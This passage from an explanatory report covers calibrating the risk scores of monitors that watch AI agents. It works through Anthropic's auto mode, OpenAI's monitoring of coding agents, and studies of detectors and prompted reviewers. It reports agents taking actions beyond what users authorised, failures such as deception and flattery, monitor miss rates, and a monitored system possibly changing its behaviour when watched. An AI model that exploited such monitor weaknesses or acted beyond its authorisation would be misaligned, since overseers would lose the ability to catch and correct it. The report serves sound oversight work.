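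Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from small tests to much larger numbers of queries. For each test query, they estimate the probability p that the model produces the harmful behaviour, even if a single try doesn't produce it. They then fit a line to the ten riskiest queries, relating −ln(−ln p) to the logarithm of how rare such a query is.

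For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a p of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase, it will be 4.1 for the riskiest query in 100,000, which means a p of about 1.7%, or one harmful response in about 60 tries. This forecast can be made even though a test of 1,000 queries would probably produce no harmful responses.

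When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the real value. In tests of the riskiest query, their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a log-normal distribution. The forecasts depend heavily on which ten queries happen to be the riskiest in the test. The method also relies on test queries and real ones coming from the same distribution, so its forecasts may not hold for a new group of customers or for an attacker who adapts to the model's defences.

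## Applying the procedure to monitors of AI systems

The invented company can correct its monitor's scores because it knows that its developers kept every failure and one in every 999 non-failures in the training set. It converts each score to odds and divides by 999. For most monitors of AI systems, developers don't know what number to divide by, because the failures in their training and test sets rarely come from a random sample of real use.

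### Where the scores come from

A prompted monitor is a general language model that follows written instructions to judge a record of an agent's actions. A trained classifier is a model, often a small language model, fitted to labelled examples. A probe is a simple formula fitted to the monitored model's internal activations, the numbers that model computes as it processes text.

| Monitor | How it produces a score | Usual source of failures | Base rate behind the score |
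|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | It states a number, or developers read off the probability of the word "yes" | Test cases for choosing the wording and cut-off | Unknown |
| Trained classifier | It outputs a probability | Often synthetic examples | The failure share in the training set, changed by any weights |
| Probe | It converts a weighted sum of activations into a probability | Usually the same examples as for a classifier | The same, if the loss weights are constant |

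The wording of a prompt can act like an unrecorded class weight. Anthropic's auto mode for its coding agent, described earlier, uses a model prompted to err on the side of blocking as its first filter. This instruction raises the model's probability of blocking by an unknown factor.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that combines a probe with a classifier. It guards one of Anthropic's Claude models against attempts to obtain help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe is a logistic regression on the activations **a** at each token:

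risk = 1 / (1 + exp[−(**w** · **a** + c)]),

where **w** is a list of fitted weights and c is a constant. If the developers had only balanced a real dataset, subtracting ln k from c would correct the probe. But they trained it on synthetic exchanges, whose mix of harmful and harmless cases does not match any real population. The training loss also gives the most weight to the tokens that the probe already scores as most harmful. The weighting therefore changes with the score, and no single k can undo it.

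The team chose cut-offs by flag rate instead of probability. They set two earlier versions to each flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's production traffic, one version flagged almost twice as much as the other (0.073% versus 0.038%), even though their flag rates had matched on WildChat.

The team ran the final system on a month of production traffic from December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. If the invented company's monitor flagged 0.05% of sessions, reviewers would get 500 a week. With 1,000 failures a week, recall could not exceed 50%, even with a perfect ranking. The flag rate determines the reviewers' workload, but anywhere from 0 to 500 of the flagged sessions could be failures.

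### Error rates measured on different populations

Anthropic's error rates for auto mode come from separate groups of actions. The false-alarm rate of 0.4% comes from 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents. The miss rate of 17% comes from 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Neither group provides a base rate, so the figures do not determine what share of blocked actions are dangerous:

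| Share of actions that are dangerous | Blocks per million actions | Dangerous actions blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12,260 | 8,300 | 68% |
| 0.1% | 4,826 | 830 | 17% |
| 0.01% | 4,083 | 83 | 2% |

The miss rate is also uncertain. Nine misses among 52 actions give a 95% interval of about 8% to 30%. The set contains only actions that employees had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

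Auto mode's miss rate was different on other test sets. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. In its August 2026 follow-up, Anthropic reports that a later version missed 11% of the dangerous commands shown to paid testers and 7% of the attacks written by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

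The follow-up also compares harm in auto mode with harm under manual approval, using only sessions that a safety pipeline had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. Neither figure is a failure rate for ordinary sessions. Comparing them assumes that the pipeline flags both kinds of session for the same reasons. If blocked actions tend to trigger flags, for instance, the auto-mode group would include many sessions in which the block had already prevented harm.

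### One detector on 44 benchmarks

Guo and colleagues tested how well calibrated one detector's probabilities are across many kinds of failure. The detector, Jev, is a commercial model that answers questions about a text with probabilities. The study's 44 benchmarks contain 7,193 labelled cases from five small language models and cover ten types of failure, including deception, leaks of private information and flattery of a user's mistaken beliefs. The main calibration results come from the 31 usable benchmarks on which Jev could answer a standard yes/no question about the failure.

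Jev ranked cases well, with a median AUROC of 0.886. Its expected calibration error was 0.047 across the pooled benchmarks, but the median error within a single benchmark was 0.168. Chance explains part of the within-benchmark error, since perfectly calibrated scores would have had a median error of about 0.074 on samples this small. But 24 of the 31 benchmarks had errors above the range expected from chance.

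The pooled figure is low because errors in different benchmarks cancel, as they did for coding and browsing sessions in the earlier example. Within a benchmark, Jev's average score typically differed from the failure rate by 12.5 percentage points. In the tests for social bias, 90% of cases were failures and the average score was 35%.

The EM method described earlier seems well suited to correcting a wrong base rate. Guo and colleagues tried it and measured the resulting decisions by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

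| Decision rule | Median F1 |
|---|---|
| Flag every case | 0.568 |
| Cut-off of 0.5 on the original scores | 0.706 |
| EM starting from a base rate of 50%, then a cut-off of 0.5 | 0.571 |
| EM starting from Jev's overall average of 34%, then a cut-off of 0.5 | 0.690 |
| Cut-off fitted on ten labelled cases | 0.793 |
| Best possible cut-off for each benchmark | 0.849 |

EM assumes that the scores were correct at the starting base rate and that only the base rate has changed. Here, the definition of a failure and the scores given to failures both changed between benchmarks, so EM's estimate can be wrong. Suppose, for example, that half of the cases are failures, and a detector gives every failure a score of 30% and every non-failure a score of 10%. A cut-off of 20% would make no mistakes. Starting from a base rate of 50%, EM averages the scores and lowers its estimate to 20%. It then lowers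 every score to match, averages again and gets 6%. The estimate continues towards zero, because EM treats low scores as evidence that failures are rare.

Ten labelled cases can be enough to show that the cut-off should be lower. On four benchmarks whose labels came from fixed rules, Jev ranked cases very well but seldom gave a score above 0.5. Fitting the cut-off on ten labelled cases raised the median F1 on those four from 0.535 to 0.829, and those benchmarks account for most of the overall gain. On the eight benchmarks with the best-checked labels, however, fitting the cut-off on ten cases lowered F1 by 0.025.

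A fitted cut-off divides cases into two groups. It is still not a risk estimate, so a company cannot multiply it by the cost of a failure. The method also depends on failures being common, but ten random sessions from the invented company would include a failure only about 1% of the time.

F1 is also the wrong target for this company. For calibrated scores, the cut-off that maximises F1 is half of the highest F1 the detector can reach. If the highest F1 is 0.85, the cut-off is a risk of about 42%, but the company's escalation threshold is 0.5%.

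Guo and colleagues suggest sending Jev's least confident decisions to a human or another model. Median accuracy was 79% over all cases and 93% on the more confident half, so this advice makes sense when failures are common and both kinds of mistake cost the same. The company would select the wrong sessions if it followed the advice, because the least confident scores are those near 50%. A session with a 3% risk would count as a confident "no", although its expected loss is $300.

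### When the prompt mentions costs

A prompt can contain both the evidence about a case and the consequences of a mistake. The consequences should affect only the threshold, but they may also change a language model's estimate of the risk.

*When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett et al., 2026) tested this on AI code reviewers. The study used 360 reported problems in Python projects, each with one proposed fix, or patch, that had passed an automated test and one that had failed it. Four reviewers, based on models from DeepSeek, xAI, Mistral and OpenAI, estimated each patch's chance of failure and decided whether to accept it. The whole study collected 15,792 responses.

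The main comparison used 400 matched pairs of prompts for each reviewer. In one prompt of each pair, both kinds of mistake were equally serious and the rejection threshold was 50%. In the other, accepting a bad patch was ten times as serious as rejecting a good one, and the threshold was 9.1%. The patch and the evidence were identical in both, so the estimated risk should have been the same.

The estimates changed by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, depending on the reviewer. Much of this was random, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Subtracting the typical change between repeated runs left 2.0 to 6.8 points. The smallest remainder, for the DeepSeek reviewer, was consistent with no effect. But the subtraction is conservative, because random changes sometimes hide the policy's effect.

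In a smaller set of matched prompts, three reviewers lowered their average estimates by 7 to 10 points when bad patches had worse consequences. This made them more likely to accept the patches the policy was meant to keep out. Mistral's model often repeated the threshold printed in the prompt as its estimate. It did so in 37 of 80 cases where a separate monitor had cleared the patch, but never gave that number in 80 matched cases without the threshold in the prompt.

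The researchers then applied the 9.1% threshold in code to the estimates from both prompts. The losses below are per problem, on a scale where rejecting one good patch is a loss of 1. Rejecting every patch would give a loss of 1.00.

| Reviewer | Its own decisions | Threshold applied to high-cost estimates | Threshold applied to equal-cost estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.13 |
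| Grok | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Mistral | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.01 |
| GPT/Codex | 3.74 | 3.53 | 1.08 |

Removing the high cost from the prompt greatly reduced the losses, but mainly because the rule then rejected almost every patch, accepting at most 2.25% with the equal-cost estimates. The study also changed the cost and the printed threshold together, so their effects on the estimates cannot be separated. Half of the patches were failures by design, so the losses do not apply to ordinary code.

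A change in the stated base rate, unlike a change in costs, should alter the estimate. When the prompt lowered the assumed failure rate from 50% to 10%, average estimates fell by 9 to 24 percentage points. The odds formula divides the odds by nine for this change, so a risk of 50% should fall by 40 points, to 10%.

Another test involved a similar calculation. The prompt included a warning that a patch would fail, along with the warning's accuracy. A warning that is 80% accurate for both passing and failing patches should multiply the odds of failure by 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. In 11 of 12 comparisons, applying such multipliers in code gave more accurate probabilities than asking the reviewer to update its estimate.

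The company should therefore ask a prompted monitor only about the evidence, and apply the base rate and costs in code. If it writes in the prompt that a missed failure costs $10,000 and then uses the 0.5% threshold, it may count the costs twice, as can happen with class weights, but here it would have no recorded factor to divide out.

### Agents that decide when to ask for help

An agent can also escalate its own work to a human. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured when eight language models from four families did so. The models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. Each model then either acted on its prediction or escalated the case.

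Most prompts included a hint with a stated accuracy, for example that a lender had approved 91% of similar applications. This accuracy varied, and a fitted line gave the value at which each model would escalate half the time. This implicit threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 92% for Llama 4 Maverick. For two other models it was above 100%, so the fitted escalation rate was still above one half at a stated accuracy of 100%.

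Under the expected-cost rule, a threshold of 53% is appropriate when an error costs about twice as much as a review, and 92% when it costs about 12 times as much. With the costs in the running example, an agent should act alone only if it is at least 99.5% likely to be right. A model's size did not predict its threshold. GPT-5-nano's was 91%, 38 points higher than the larger GPT-5-mini's.

The researchers also removed the hints and inferred each model's predicted accuracy from its escalation rate. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition (66%). GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, with a predicted accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But in individual conditions, its predicted accuracy ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high, and these errors cancelled in the average, as Jev's did.

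Telling a model the costs helped more when it could also reason at length. The researchers scored decisions against the best policy for errors that cost four times as much as escalation:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B: correct decisions | GPT-5-mini: correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62% | 65% |
| Costs stated | 64% | 76% |
| More reasoning | 62% | 73% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 79% | 87% |

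These results are consistent with the study of code reviewers. A model has to account for how bad each kind of error is when it makes the final decision, but not when it supplies a probability to someone else's decision rule.

The researchers also trained Qwen3.5-9B to write out the expected-cost calculation. When a hint supplied the probability, the trained model made almost no mistakes, even on a type of task that was not in its training data. Without a hint, it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At the four-to-one cost ratio, it then chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time, so although it had learned to apply a threshold, it still needed a good risk estimate.

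Newer models may behave differently, and the models in this study were wrong in more than a fifth of cases, far more often than the agents in the running example. The study is more useful as a test design. A company can give its own agent cases with known risks and find out at what level of risk the agent starts to escalate.

### What OpenAI's alert counts show

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model, checked 99.9% of the agents' traffic, including their reasoning. The monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts and none at the highest severity over tens of millions of trajectories (records of agents' work). OpenAI could not confidently measure how many cases the monitor missed.

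Suppose there were 20 million trajectories. The moderate alerts then amount to 50 per million, which is an upper limit on the rate of moderate failures that the monitor caught and rated correctly. The rate of all moderate failures also depends on recall and on how many alerts were correct:

| Share of moderate failures caught | Failures per million if every alert was correct | Failures per million if half were correct |
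|---|---|---|
| 90% | 56 | 28 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 |
| 10% | 500 | 250 |

The monitor raised no alerts at the highest severity. If trajectories are independent, the zero-failure bound limits the rate of such alerts to about 3 in 20 million. The rate of the most severe failures could be higher, because a monitor that missed all of them would also have raised no such alerts.

The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently. This is some evidence of good recall, and its strength depends on the number of reports. With 30 reports, the monitor's recall for such cases would be at least 90%, with 95% confidence. But people tend to report failures that are easy to see, and those may also be easier for a monitor to catch.

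OpenAI evaluated a newer monitoring system by replaying a small set of situations in which a model had taken misaligned actions. The new system caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones it missed to be low-severity. Replaying known failures is a good way to compare two monitors because both face the same cases, but it does not measure recall for failures that nobody has found.

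Randomly auditing trajectories without alerts would directly measure how often the monitor misses failures. Showing that it misses fewer than 50 per million of these trajectories would take about 60,000 audits with no failures found. At the invented company's price of $50 per audit, this would cost $3 million.

### What a risk estimate needs before it drives escalation

A complete estimate for one session might read: "a 1.2% risk (0.8% to 1.8%) that an expert reviewer would confirm a failure in this session within seven days of its end". The record behind it should name the agent and monitor versions, the type of session and the dates of the labels used for calibration. Six things make such an estimate usable:

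1. The event and time span need a definition. A risk per action is different from a risk per session. If each of 100 actions has an independent 0.01% risk, the session has a risk of about 1%, which is above the company's threshold. False alarms add up in the same way. At a rate of 0.4% per action, a third of harmless sessions with 100 actions would have at least one. The labels must also match the event. In one benchmark for flattery, Guo and colleagues found that the official label recorded whether the answer was wrong. Giving Jev the right answer raised its AUROC on that label from 0.54 to 0.94. When they relabelled the cases by whether the model had moved towards the user's opinion, the same change lowered its AUROC from 0.71 to 0.29.

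2. The estimate needs a named population and fixed model versions. In a test against human labels, Jev agreed with people as well as an existing automated scorer did overall, with a kappa of 0.81 for both. On responses written by GPT-3.5, Jev's kappa was only 0.67, compared with 0.79 for the scorer, and no choice of cut-off closed the gap. Cheating rates also vary widely between agent models, as described earlier. The monitor's version matters too. Jev's supplier offers a "latest" name that can switch to a new release, so a company that uses it could find its calibration map attached to a different model.

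3. A natural-rate sample must anchor the probabilities. Until the company has enough labelled failures to fit at least an intercept, it should not show the scores of a prompted monitor, or of one trained on synthetic failures, to anyone as risks.

4. Costs must stay out of the probability. The company can check this by scoring the same few hundred sessions under two prompts that differ only in the stated costs, and scoring them again with one prompt unchanged. If the scores move more between the two prompts than between the repeated runs, the costs are affecting the estimate.

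5. The estimate needs an interval near the threshold. Suppose that 15,000 sessions a week have an estimated risk of 0.5%, but their real risk is equally likely to be 0.2% or 0.8%. On average, reviewing them neither saves nor loses money. If the company knew the real risk, it would review them only at 0.8%, which would save $30 per session. The information is therefore worth $15 per session on average, or $225,000 a week. Labelling 4,000 of the sessions would cost $200,000 once. It would be expected to find 8 failures at the lower risk and 32 at the higher one, which is enough to tell them apart.

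6. The company should decide in advance what will trigger a new check. Any change to the agent's model, its instructions, the monitor's model or its prompt should do so. So should an unusual count of confirmed failures. If reviewers normally find 500 failures a week among the top 5,000 sessions, random variation alone would rarely take the count below 430 or above 570. Failures that occur in clusters vary more, so the company should widen these limits to match past weeks. Regular audits of unflagged sessions should continue even when the count is stable, because a monitored system may change its behaviour in response to monitoring, which breaks the assumptions of prior shift.
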